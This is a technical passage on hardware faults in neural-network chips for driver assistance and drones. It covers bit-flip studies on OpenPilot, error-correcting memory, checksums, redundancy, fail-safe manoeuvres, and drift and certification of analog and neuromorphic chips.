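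OpenPilot had few accidents mainly because it handed control back to the driver, which it did in 21.4% of runs with random faults. When the faults were in the 50 most important weights, it did so in only 18.3% of runs, even though hazards were almost nine times as frequent. Its checks evidently detected other faults better than the most dangerous ones. The low accident figures also assume that the driver responds properly, so they are weak evidence that a driverless car would be safe.

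Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, went further in looking for the worst faults in OpenPilot. They flipped candidate bits in the 100 most important weights one by one and measured how far each flip moved the predicted path forwards or sideways. They kept the most harmful flip and searched for a second to add to it. In the simulator, they activated both flips at a dangerous moment, such as when the car was close behind another and catching up.

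Random faults caused no accidents in these tests. Flipping the selected bits caused a forward collision in 24.5% of runs and a side collision in 61%. Timing made little difference. When the same bits flipped at a random moment between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, the rates were 21.5% and 59%.

The comparison with random faults is uneven because Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in the random runs, while their search could also choose exponent bits, which usually do more damage. The choice of bits may also explain why faults in the 50 most important weights caused no more hazards than normal driving in their tests, but caused many in tests by Schmedding and colleagues.

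Neither percentage is the probability of an accident on the road. Random injection estimates how often a fault is dangerous once it has occurred, and a safety case needs that figure, multiplied by the rate of faults, to estimate risk. A search shows how bad the consequences of a fault can be, but OpenPilot's network has about 186 million weight bits, so a random flip is very unlikely to hit one particular bit that the search found. Search results help engineers decide which weights to protect, and they matter more if an attacker can choose which bits to flip.

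There is little evidence from real roads that hardware faults have contributed to crashes. Schmedding and colleagues state that transient faults already have, but they cite only a 2013 news article about a case involving Toyota. A flipped bit usually leaves no trace after a restart, so the lack of confirmed cases does not rule them out.

### Drones

Fewer studies cover drones. *MAVFI* (2021) presents a tool that injects faults into the perception, planning and control software of a simulated drone. In its main example, a fault in the motion planner corrupts the planned trajectory, which corrupts a flight command.

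Many drones run perception and planning on a companion computer and low-level flight control on a separate microcontroller. A fault in the companion computer can send the drone towards an obstacle, but the microcontroller can still keep it level. This protection is weaker if the two share a board and a power supply, since a voltage problem could disturb both. A car that detects a fault can often brake to a stop, but a drone has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land.

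## Detecting and surviving faults during operation

A car or drone can react to a chip fault only if something detects it in time. Safety mechanisms are circuits and programs that detect faults or limit their effects. Each mechanism misses some faults, so chip designers usually combine several.

### Coverage and time

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous hardware faults that safety mechanisms detect or control. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, bases it on failure rates, as Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* explains, so common faults count for more than rare ones:

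coverage = rate of dangerous faults detected or controlled ÷ rate of all dangerous faults

Suppose dangerous faults occur at 200 FIT in a chip's memory and at 50 FIT in its logic. If the safety mechanisms catch 99% of the memory faults and 60% of the logic faults, they miss 2 FIT in the memory and 20 FIT in the logic. Overall, they catch 228 of the 250 FIT, so coverage is about 91%. Better memory protection would hardly improve this, because 20 of the 22 FIT they miss are in the logic.

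Engineers estimate coverage by injecting faults and counting how many the mechanisms catch. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) notes that whether a chip meets its ASIL often depends on coverage, but that injecting every possible fault into a complex automotive chip takes too many resources to be practical.

A mechanism also has to be fast enough. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event, and everything that follows the fault has to fit into it:

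detection time + reaction time + time to reach a safe state ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

Texas Instruments describes some tests for its chips that run continuously and others that run only when software starts them. When a test runs periodically, a fault can go undetected for as long as the interval between runs.

The fault described earlier makes a car accelerate sideways at 1 metre per second squared. If the car has half a metre to spare in its lane, it will cross the line after one second. By then it will also be moving sideways at 1 metre per second, so the correction has to begin earlier. If the car can steer back equally hard, it has about 0.7 seconds to detect the fault and react. In practice the limit is less precise, because engineers have to decide when the hazard begins. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) criticises current practice for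 relying on subjective judgement.

### Wrong computation and wrong perception

Detecting a hardware fault is different from detecting a wrong perception. If the network is too weak to recognise the man in the dark coat, a test of the chip's arithmetic finds no error, because his score of 0.31 is the correct result for that network. A radar that detects an obstacle can reveal the mistake, but not whether the network or the chip caused it.

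The cause determines what the vehicle should do. Repeating the calculation may remove the effect of a soft error, but a weak network will produce 0.31 again.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores a few check bits with each word of data. Each check bit makes the number of ones in a certain group of bits even. In a classic seven-bit code, the check bits are at positions 1, 2 and 4, and their groups are:

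- check 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail but check 1 does not. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 6, the position of the wrong bit, and the memory flips that bit back. One more check bit over the whole word lets the memory detect that two bits have flipped, but not which two. A common version uses 8 check bits for 64 bits of data, or 12.5% more memory.

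When two bits flip, the program normally stops. In *Aspis*, Schmedding, Yang and colleagues advise against this in safety-critical systems. They cite a field study of DDR4 memory chips in which faults affecting several bits were as common as single-bit flips. Stronger error-correcting codes can correct many of these faults, but the researchers call the overhead prohibitive. Their own software adds redundant data only for the weights that most affect the network's output.

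Weights are easier to protect than intermediate results because they do not change while the vehicle is running. If two bits of a weight flip, the computer can reload a clean copy from permanent storage instead of shutting down. It can also regularly read through the memory and correct single flips before a second one hits the same word. This technique, called scrubbing, also repairs the configuration memory of an FPGA.

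*Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the extra circuits needed for error-correcting codes (ECC) may be too expensive for cheap embedded devices. ECC also does not protect against arithmetic errors. If a faulty multiplier produces 7 instead of 47, the memory stores the 7 with valid check bits.

### Duplicated circuits

In a lockstep processor, two cores execute the same instructions and a comparator checks their outputs at every clock tick. ISO (2018) notes in its vocabulary for road-vehicle safety that such a pair misses a failure only if both cores fail in exactly the same way. Designers often run one core a few ticks behind the other, so that a dip in the supply voltage disturbs them at different points in the program.

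Duplicating a whole accelerator takes a lot of space and power, so the Ethos-U55 study duplicated only selected blocks. *RedMulE-FT* (Wiese, Item and colleagues, 2025) instead duplicates calculations across an accelerator's existing multipliers. The small research design has 12 rows of four multipliers. In fault-tolerant mode, neighbouring rows compute the same outputs, and a checker compares them before the chip stores the result.

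All rows receive each weight over shared wires, so a corrupted weight would make both rows wrong in the same way and the checker would find no difference. The designers therefore added a parity bit to each weight and a parity check at every multiplier, which detects a single flipped bit. They also duplicated the control circuits. When a check fails, the accelerator stops and alerts the processor, which restarts the calculation.

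Wiese and colleagues injected a million single faults into each version in simulation:

| Version | Wrong result or hang | Correct after a repeat | Extra area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 7.08% | 0% | None |
| Data protected | 0.65% | 11.35% | 2.3% |
| Data and control protected | No cases | 12.55% | 25.2% |

Data protection alone removed about 91% of the dangerous outcomes. Protecting the control circuits removed the rest but added ten times as much area, although that area would be a smaller share of an accelerator with more multipliers. More faults triggered a repeat than would have caused an error in the unprotected version, so the accelerator repeats some calculations unnecessarily.

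The main drawback is that the fault-tolerant mode halves speed, because two rows do the work of one. The tests also did not cover the clock and reset wiring or the possibility of another fault during the repeat. Repeating a calculation does not help against permanent damage, since the damaged row will be wrong again.

Some designs save time by duplicating only part of the work. *FORTALESA* (2025) varies the amount of redundancy according to how vulnerable each layer is. It reports speed-ups of up to three times and needs a sixth of the resources of permanent redundancy. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), an accelerator for satellites, has a redundant mode that engineers can turn off. Ruospo and colleagues warn that even new weights can alter a network's sensitivity to faults, so engineers have to recheck which layers need the most redundancy whenever the network changes.

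In *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026), an ordinary processor recomputes a small sample of an FPGA accelerator's results. Checking the most influential 5% of the network's multiply-and-add steps caught every misclassification in the tests. The processor can recompute only about 7.6% of a layer's steps in the time the accelerator takes to run the whole layer, so the method depends on choosing the right steps for each network.

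### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of matrix products, and a checksum can test a whole product with little extra work. Take a layer with the weights (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the input (5, 6). Its outputs are:

1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17
3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

The developer adds up the weights in each column beforehand, which gives (4, 6). The chip then applies these sums to the same input:

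4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56

The outputs, 17 and 39, should add up to 56. If a fault changes the 39 to 47, they add up to 64 instead, and the chip detects the error.

*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes how a second checksum can locate and correct a single wrong output. This checksum counts the first row once, the second row twice, and so on. Here the weighted column sums are (7, 10), which give 95 for this input, matching the weighted total of the correct outputs, 17 + 2 × 39. With the wrong output of 47, the weighted total is 111, which is 16 too high, while the plain total is 8 too high. Since 16/8 = 2, the second output is wrong, and subtracting 8 restores it to 39.

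For a layer with 256 outputs, one checksum adds about 0.4% to the number of multiplications. But it covers only the matrix product, so it does not detect faults in the activation function. It also does not detect a corrupted input, because both sides of the comparison use that input.

The developer also has to compute the column sums before a fault can occur. If the weight 3 becomes 7, the second output is 59 and the total is 76, which does not match the stored checksum of 56. But if the chip calculates new column sums from the corrupted weights, it gets (8, 6), which also give 76, so the check misses the fault.

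On a healthy chip, the two totals match exactly if the chip uses integers and compares the totals before it rescales and clips the outputs. With floating-point numbers, rounding can make the totals differ slightly. For example, if rounding turns the outputs into 17.01 and 38.98, their sum is 55.99 instead of 56. The chip therefore needs a tolerance, and it misses any fault that changes the sum by less than that tolerance.

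A traditional rule sets the relative tolerance to K × u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the rounding error of a single operation. The rule is valid only if K × u is at most 0.01. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) reports that for sums of 4,096 products, K × u is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 32 in the 16-bit format BF16, so the rule is useless in BF16.

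Khosla instead measured about 80 million differences on a healthy GPU and chose a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million matrix products. The checksum then caught these shares of single bit flips in the output:

| Flipped bit | Caught |
|---|---|
| One of the four highest exponent bits | 83% |
| One of the four lowest exponent bits | 69% |
| Sign | 78% |
| One of the four highest fraction bits | 5% |
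| One of the three lowest fraction bits | 0% |

Overall, the checksum caught 76% of exponent flips, short of the 90% target Khosla set before the tests. But the flips it misses most often are the ones that change a number least.

Two implementation details had a large effect. An earlier version added up all the rows and compared only the grand totals, and it missed every sign flip. Khosla's analysis program also counted some of the largest errors as undetected, because they produced non-finite values and the comparison with the tolerance returned false. A safety mechanism with the same bug would miss those errors.

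At one false alarm per million matrix products, a network that computes 50 products per image at 30 images a second would produce a false alarm about every 11 minutes. An alarm should therefore trigger a repeat of the calculation, not an emergency stop. If the chip always adds in the same order and the repeat gives exactly the same bits, the cause is probably harmless rounding or a fault that is still present, rather than a brief fault in the arithmetic.

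Gao and colleagues calculate a separate tolerance for each row from the spread of its numbers. Their method raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting and caught all flips in the four highest exponent bits, compared with 83% for Khosla's. The two tests used different matrices and different rules for the tolerance, so the figures are not directly comparable. Checking the result while it is still in a 32-bit register, before the chip rounds it to 16 bits, makes the method about 1,000 times more sensitive.

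On a Huawei data-centre accelerator, the checksum added 12% to the computing time on average, while duplicating the calculation added more than 200%. However, real hardware may be harder to check than these tests suggest. Khosla cites a study of data-centre computers with known faults in which a checksum in 32-bit arithmetic missed the errors on 14 of 15 machines, apparently because the errors were small enough to be mistaken for rounding. Errors that small are less likely to change a network's decision, but a safety case would have to show this for the specific network.

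### Limits on values

A simpler mechanism limits the size of intermediate results. The developer runs the network on many images, records the largest value in each layer and programs the chip to reduce anything larger to that value. If the largest recorded value is 20 and a flipped exponent bit produces 10³⁸, the next layer receives 20. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman proposed this kind of range restriction in 2021 as a way to correct faults with little extra computation.

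Results from Ruospo and colleagues suggest that protecting only the exponent bits of the weights can be effective for floating-point networks. They forced individual weight bits to 0 or 1 in a digit classifier and a small object detector, testing roughly 9,000 faults per layer. All the faults that seriously changed the output were in exponent bits.

The limit requires one comparison per value. It has no effect on errors within the normal range, such as 15 becoming 2, and like static quantization, it can cut off correct values that are larger than any in the test images. It is also less useful on an 8-bit chip, which already clips every output at 127, because 127 is close to the largest normal value if the developer chose the scale well.

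### Self-tests

A built-in self-test sends known patterns through a circuit and compares the results with stored correct results. It can find permanent damage in parts of the chip that the network rarely uses. But the circuit cannot do its normal work during the test, so vehicles often run the test at start-up. If a multiplier fails after that, the fault may go undetected until the next start.

Stored images can replace some of the special test circuits. The best-known result comes from *Toward Functional Safety of Systolic Array-Based Deep Learning Hardware Accelerators* (2021) by Kundu, Banerjee and colleagues at Intel and the University of Texas at Dallas. They simulated a 256 by 256 systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass data to their neighbours at each clock tick, and injected faults that leave a wire stuck at 0 or 1.

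*Safety Grading in DNNs. Innovation in Verification* (Murphy, 2024) summarises how researchers chose images to reveal faults in a neural network. They sorted the available images by the network's highest class score for each and kept the ten with the lowest. These ten images revealed every fault that made the network misclassify 5% of images, while ten random images revealed only 25% of those faults. The chosen images work better because even a small error is likely to change the network's answer when no class has a high score.

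The network had only three hidden layers and ten classes, and the images showed digits, clothing and small everyday scenes. Murphy's co-reviewers doubt that the result carries over directly to cars, and note that the study did not compare the images with commercial self-test circuits. The 100% figure covers only faults that reduce this network's accuracy. A defect that is harmless today could matter after an update, so engineers would have to choose new images for each network. Comparing the exact scores, not just the label, should reveal more faults with the same images.

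Other tests are short enough to run while the vehicle is moving. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) describes a test that sends four inputs through the array each time the chip loads a new block of weights. The test cannot expose every defect, but a correct response shows with very high certainty that the array will compute correctly with the weights just loaded. The circuits added for this test took up 3% of the area of a small 8-by-8 array.

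*FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian and Wan, 2026) also locates the damage, by feeding each row of a column a different number, chosen so that no two share a factor, such as 3, 5 and 7. If a weight is 4 too high in the row that receives 5, the column's output is 20 too high. The error must be in that row, because 20 is not divisible by 3 or 7. If every row received a 1 instead, the output would be 4 too high whichever row had the faulty weight. The method can still give an ambiguous result, such as an output that is 15 too high, because 15 is divisible by both 3 and 5.

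For 16-bit integers and arrays of up to 256 by 256, one test finds the faulty row with a probability above 98%. The test takes less than 1% of the time the array needs for one block of normal work. The chip might then be able to continue without that row, at lower speed.

In *Functional Criticality Analysis of Structural Faults in AI Accelerators*, Chaudhuri, Talukdar and colleagues classify faults in a systolic array by whether they affect its function, which can help designers focus their tests on the harmful ones.

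### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check compares the network's output with what is physically possible or with other evidence. If the network estimates that a car ahead is 20 metres away in one image and 35 metres away in the next, a thirtieth of a second later, the car would have to be moving away at 450 metres per second. The software can reject the new value and briefly use a prediction from earlier images.

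Checks across images work well against brief faults, which usually affect only one or two frames. They are weak against a corrupted weight, which can cause the same error in every image, so that the outputs look consistent. They are also weak against a network that never recognises people in dark coats, for the same reason. A strict check can also reject correct outputs, such as the detection of a child who suddenly appears from behind a van. In 2022, Jha, Cui and colleagues proposed using the similarity of successive sensor readings to detect dangerous faults in a vehicle's computers.

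Comparing results from different sensors can detect errors that last. If the radar reports an object for two seconds and the camera network does not, one of them is probably wrong. But the chip may not be the cause. The faults that *FaultGene* injects include late sensor data and small errors in a sensor's position and angle, either of which can make two healthy systems disagree.

These checks need little computing power because they work on a short list of objects instead of millions of weights. But their coverage is hard to predict. The checks in OpenPilot, for example, caught a smaller share of the most dangerous weight faults than of random ones.

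### Two identical chips

Some vehicle designs run the same network on two identical chips and compare the outputs. This works very well against random faults. If each chip produces silent errors at a rate of 100 FIT and the faults are independent, both chips will be wrong in the same thirtieth of a second about once in 5 × 10¹⁸ hours. Even then, the comparison misses the errors only if they match.

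The chips are less independent if they share a power supply, a clock or a cooling system. When one event makes several parts fail, ISO calls it a common cause failure. A voltage dip that affects both chips once in a billion hours is far more likely than two separate faults at the same moment. The dip goes undetected only if it causes the same error in both chips.

Comparing the outputs of identical chips cannot detect a weak network or a conversion error, even with a third chip, because every chip then gives the man in the dark coat the same score of 0.31.

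The usual way to keep two redundant channels from failing together is to make them different. Using a different type of chip in each could reveal a design error in one of them, but it does little to catch perception errors. In Shin's test of one 8-bit ResNet-50 on several processors, the network misclassified about 250 of 1,000 images. Even the two processors that differed most disagreed on only 42 images, so at least 83% of their mistakes, or about 208, were identical. Differences in rounding would also cause false alarms, about one a second on video of similar difficulty at 30 frames per second.

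A different network on the second chip has a better chance than a copy of the first of recognising a pedestrian the first one misses. How much it helps depends on how often both networks make the same mistake. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. If the second network misses 10% of the pedestrians the first one misses, both fail once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

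Separately developed networks are likely to share mistakes, because developers often train on similar images and use similar designs, and because a half-hidden person at dusk is hard to detect in any camera image. Ordinary software has shown the same problem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written programs for the same task on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

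Carmakers rarely publish how often their networks' errors coincide, and engineers writing a safety case should not assume the errors are independent without measuring this. Using different kinds of sensors may help more than using different networks. Radar doesn't need daylight, so there is no particular reason to expect it to fail when the camera does.

Developers also have to decide what the car does when the channels disagree. If it brakes whenever either network detects a pedestrian, it misses fewer people but brakes more often for no reason, which can cause rear-end collisions. Requiring both networks to agree reduces needless braking, but the car then misses more people.

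### What a car does after a fault

A moving car cannot simply switch off when it detects a fault, as many machines can. Braking from 100 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes about 7 seconds and 96 metres, and something has to steer the car during that time.

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) distinguishes systems by what they can still do after a fault. A fail-operational system continues with full performance, and a fail-degraded one continues with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed. A fail-safe system abandons the journey but still reaches a safe state. If the normal driving system still works well enough, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder. If not, a separate function called Safe Halt stops the car.

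The simplest fallback follows a stopping path that the main computer planned before the fault. It needs little computing power, but it cannot react to a cyclist who enters the path afterwards. A fallback with its own sensors and a small network can react to the cyclist, but it costs more.

Switching logic also has to decide which channel controls the car. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires this logic to meet ASIL D and to switch channels within the fault-tolerant time interval. If the logic fails, it could hand control to the broken channel, so it has to be simple enough to verify thoroughly. The system also must not start automated driving unless all its components report that they are ready.

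With three channels, the car can follow the majority and keep driving after one fails. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) analyses such designs, including the effect of limiting how long a car may drive in a degraded state. The limit matters because a second fault may leave no working majority. If the remaining channels have a combined failure rate of 1,000 FIT, the chance of another failure is about 1 in 12 million during a five-minute drive to a safe place, but 1 in 100,000 over ten hours of driving.

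### What a drone does after a fault

A drone may have even less time. Suppose one is flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and is 15 metres away when its vision chip fails. Braking takes 10 metres, so the drone has half a second to detect the fault and start braking.

If a separate flight controller still works, a drone with several rotors can stop in the air and hover while the vision computer restarts and runs a self-test. A restart removes most soft errors. If the fault is permanent, the drone still has to come down somewhere:

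- It can fly home using satellite positioning, but without vision it may hit a crane or a power line that isn't on its map.
- It can land where it is, but it may not be able to tell whether there are people below.
- It can stop its motors and open a parachute, which limits the force of the impact but gives up control over where it lands.

Hovering also uses battery, so the drone cannot wait long before choosing. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover and has to circle.

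A second vision computer would help, but it adds weight, and a backup that is always ready uses power even when nothing is wrong.

A drone without a backup must rely on simpler equipment. With a small distance sensor connected directly to it, the flight controller can stop the drone in front of a wall without using a neural network. It can also reject commands that would take the drone too low or outside its permitted area. Such run-time monitors play a part in aviation approval. Operators can reduce the remaining risk by planning routes over empty ground with landing sites along the way, so that a drone that loses its vision does not have to choose a landing site by itself.

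## Analog and neuromorphic chips

Testing a chip, or proving something about it, is easiest if the deployed network is one fixed function D(x) that every copy computes identically. Digital chips can achieve this if engineers fix the rounding and the order of additions. Analog chips cannot. Two copies of the same analog chip hold slightly different weights, those weights change with age and temperature, and electrical noise alters the result from one run to the next. The output then depends on more than the image:

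D(x; chip, age, temperature, noise)

A factory test measures the function an analog chip computes on one day and at one temperature, but that function can vary between chips, over time and with temperature. Analog neuromorphic chips, which compute with brief pulses, have the same problem, though digital versions largely avoid it.

### Weights as conductances

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as a conductance and computes with the resulting currents. A conductance cannot be negative, so each weight usually needs at least two cells, one for positive and one for negative values, and the chip subtracts their currents. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, convert a trained weight W into a target conductance with

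G = W × Gmax / Wmax

Gmax is the highest conductance that the cells can reliably hold, here 25 microsiemens, and Wmax is the largest weight in the layer. If Wmax is 1, a weight of 0.30 becomes 7.5 microsiemens in the positive cell, and a weight of −0.10 becomes 2.5 microsiemens in the negative cell. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts then produce currents of 1.5 and 0.25 microamps. The difference, 1.25 microamps, represents 0.30 × 0.2 − 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.05. A converter turns the current into a digital number for the next step.

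Joshi and colleagues, most of them at IBM, used phase-change memory, whose material conducts well as a crystal and poorly when its atoms are disordered. A current pulse melts a tiny region, which solidifies in the disordered state, and the size of that region sets the conductance. The programming circuit applies a pulse, reads the cell, adjusts the pulse and applies it again.

The result is still imprecise, with a typical error of 0.94 microsiemens, or about 0.038 on a scale where the largest weight is 1. That is about 16 times the typical rounding error of an 8-bit weight. In the 576-product convolution described earlier, it would increase the typical error of the sum from about 0.05 to 0.9.

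*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger chip, with 64 arrays of 256 by 256 weights. Its multiplications were about as precise as those of a digital chip with 3- to 4-bit weights. Even so, a classifier for the small colour photos of CIFAR-10 scored 92.81% on the chip and 93.67% in software. An image-captioning network had almost the same average scores on both, but some of its captions differed.

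### Drift

After programming, the conductance of a phase-change cell falls, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Both IBM studies describe this with the same law:

G(t) = G₀·(t/t₀)^−ν

G₀ is the conductance at a reference time t₀ after programming, and ν is the drift exponent. Take t₀ = 1 second and ν = 0.05. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the remaining share is

31,500,000^−0.05 ≈ 0.42

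Without correction, the conductance falls to 57% of its one-second value after a day and 42% after a year. It drops by 11% with each tenfold increase in age.

Multiplying the chip's outputs by 1/0.42 would recover the original network only if every cell drifted at the same rate, but ν differs from cell to cell. After a year, a cell with ν = 0.04 has kept 50% of its conductance, while one with ν = 0.06 has kept only 35%. Applying the same correction to both leaves the first weight 19% too large and the second 16% too small.

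Even modest drift can ruin a network. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, ν averaged about 0.06. Their classifier scored 93.75% on CIFAR-10 when tested 25 seconds after programming. Without correction, its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. By the drift law, the average conductance had dropped only about 20% in that time, but the loss recurs in every layer, so the signal fades as it passes through the network.

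### Training for noise and correcting drift

Developers can prepare a network for imprecise weights by adding random noise to them during training. Joshi and colleagues added fresh noise each time an image passed through the network, with a standard deviation of 3.8% of the layer's largest weight, but applied the training updates to the noise-free weights. On simulated phase-change cells, the network lost less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary software. For a larger network on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, noise training raised accuracy after programming by about 6 points, to 71.6%. The same trained network can run on many chips, whereas training on the hardware has to be repeated for each chip.

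Noise training does not stop drift, so the chip also needs correction while in use. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* describes a simple method. Right after programming, the chip processes some test inputs and stores the total size of its outputs, say 1,000. A day later, the same inputs might give 570, so the chip multiplies its outputs by 1,000/570, or about 1.75.

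Joshi and colleagues also tried a more thorough recalibration, in which the chip processes 2,600 training images while otherwise idle and updates the stored averages in its batch-normalization layers. They suggest the procedure could also correct for temperature changes, which would matter in a car that starts in frost and heats up in traffic.

Work on other kinds of memory cell shows comparable recoveries. *VeRA+* (2026) adds a small, trained digital correction to resistive memory, where the conductance depends on the state of a thin film. It reports measurements made a week after programming. In *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026) studied floating-gate cells, which hold weights as trapped charge. They measured charge loss on a real array and used the measurements to simulate complete networks.

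| Cells | Correction | Time since programming | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change (Joshi and colleagues) | None | About 1,000 seconds | 10% |
| Phase-change (same network) | One scaling factor per layer | 1 day | Above 92.6% |
| Phase-change (same network) | Updated batch-normalization averages | 1 day | Above 93.5% |
| Resistive memory (*VeRA+*) | Small digital correction | 1 week | Close to the drift-free network |
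| Floating gate (Brazzini and colleagues) | Circuit compensation and updated averages | 60 days | Within 2–4% of the original, in simulation |

These periods are short compared with the life of a car. Joshi and colleagues extrapolate to a year with a model fitted to one day of measurements. In that simulation, the ImageNet classifier's accuracy stays above 71%, but only with recalibration and with its first and last layers running on digital circuits.

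Reprogramming the cells resets the drift, but *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) notes that this takes hardware and system resources. Reprogramming also returns the cells to the period when they drift fastest. With ν = 0.05, a cell loses 11% of its conductance between one and ten seconds after programming, but only about 3% during its second year.

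### Computing with spikes

A neuron in a neuromorphic chip adds up incoming pulses, called spikes, and sends one of its own when the total crosses a threshold. Between spikes, part of the total leaks away, so timing matters. In a simplified form, the neuron's state v at time step t is

v[t] = λ·v[t−1] + w₁s₁[t] + … + wₙsₙ[t]

Each s is 1 if a spike arrives on that connection and 0 if not, and λ is the fraction of the state that remains after one step. Suppose λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and each spike adds 0.6. Two spikes in successive steps bring v to 0.54 + 0.6 = 1.14, so the neuron fires and resets. If they arrive five steps apart, v reaches only about 0.95 and the neuron does not fire.

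*Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2* (2021) explains that Intel's neuromorphic chips, Loihi and Loihi 2, calculate such equations digitally, in discrete time steps. Developers can therefore reproduce the calculations exactly. In *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2023), Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues copied Loihi's integer ranges and its rounding towards zero in their simulator, and the simulated neurons matched those on the chip exactly. Engineers can test a chip like this bit for bit, as they would an ordinary digital accelerator. They also have to specify how the software assigns camera signals to time steps, because moving a spike by a few steps can change the output.

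In an analog neuron, a capacitor can hold the state, and a circuit compares the capacitor's voltage with the threshold. If a manufacturing difference raises the threshold by 15%, the neuron in the example no longer fires at 1.14. *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) reports that such differences make each neuron and synapse of BrainScaleS-2, a research chip, respond differently to similar input. Its users adjust the circuits on every chip, and *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) describes storing the calibration results for each chip.

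Calibration leaves some variation. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017), a study of an earlier BrainScaleS system, calls training with the hardware in the loop essential for networks that are sensitive to this variation. Such training tailors the weights to one device, so even the trained model differs between copies of the chip. Spiking networks can also suffer from drift. In *Experimental Demonstration of Supervised Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, researchers stored a spiking network's weights in phase-change cells, and output spikes began to disappear as the cells' conductances fell.

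### What a test certificate can mean

In *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy differs between copies of one chip design. The chip stores weights as the sizes of capacitors and sorts 8-by-8 black-and-white images of arrows into four directions. They ran 4,078 test images ten times on each of five chips. Each chip's average accuracy was between 0.84 and 2.18 percentage points below the software's. Accuracy varied by less than 0.14 points between runs on the same chip.

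However, all five chips matched the software's answer in every run for only 90.3% of the images. For most of the other images, a neuron was so close to its switching threshold that a few millivolts could change the result. A certificate guaranteeing the software's answer for each image would be false for all five chips, but a guarantee of accuracy within 2.5 points would have held on this test set.

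A certificate for an analog design therefore has to state limits and conditions. It could guarantee, for example, that accuracy stays above 92% between −40 and 85 °C for up to 30 days after recalibration. No published acceptance standard seems to set such limits for analog neural-network chips.

Testing a few chips is not enough to support the guarantee. If five chips all pass, a manufacturer can be 95% confident only that no more than 45% of the production run is faulty. Showing that fewer than one chip in 1,000 is faulty requires testing about 3,000 without a failure, so a manufacturer would probably test every chip instead. At 30 images a second, a test with 100,000 images takes 56 minutes per chip. Using images on which the network's decision is close would reveal differences sooner, judging by where Raghav and colleagues found errors.

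The minimum score on the factory test has to be higher than the accuracy the manufacturer guarantees. Suppose a chip may lose 1 percentage point of accuracy before its next recalibration, and testing on 10,000 images adds a statistical margin of about 0.4 points. To guarantee 92%, the manufacturer should accept only chips that score at least 93.4%. This minimum covers only average accuracy, so accuracy on pedestrians needs a separate one.

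Recalibration further complicates the certificate because it changes the deployed network, as new calibration images did in Rane's conversions. A recalibrated chip therefore needs at least a short acceptance test before the car drives off, and the vehicle needs a planned response in case the chip fails the test.

Formal proofs are also weaker for these chips. They require a limit on how much the chip can differ from the trained model, but random noise often has no strict maximum. Engineers can at best show that a dangerous difference is very unlikely, and only if their noise model is right.

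### Finding faults among normal deviations

A self-test for a digital chip can require an exact match with a stored result, but even a healthy analog chip deviates from that result. In one of the 64 arrays that Le Gallo and colleagues tested, 1.6% of the weight cells, or about 1,000, could not reach the required low and high levels, yet the chip worked well. *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (2023) reports that permanently stuck cells can make up as much as 10% of an array. It proposes checking for a shift in the overall distribution of the network's outputs instead of checking single cells.

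*Online Soft Error Tolerance in ReRAM Crossbars for Deep Learning Accelerators* (2024) proposes sending a test input through the array just before the real one and comparing the digitized outputs with those of a fault-free array. This can reveal new damage, but not changes too small to alter the digitized outputs.

Checksums also work in analog form. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design proposal, adds checksum columns to the array, but normal noise requires a wide tolerance. Suppose 256 outputs each have independent noise of size σ. Their sum has noise of 16σ. A tolerance of five times that, or 80σ, causes a false alarm about once in 1.7 million checks, but a single output could be wrong by almost 80σ without setting off the alarm. Checking groups of 16 outputs reduces the tolerance to 20σ but requires 16 checksum columns instead of one.

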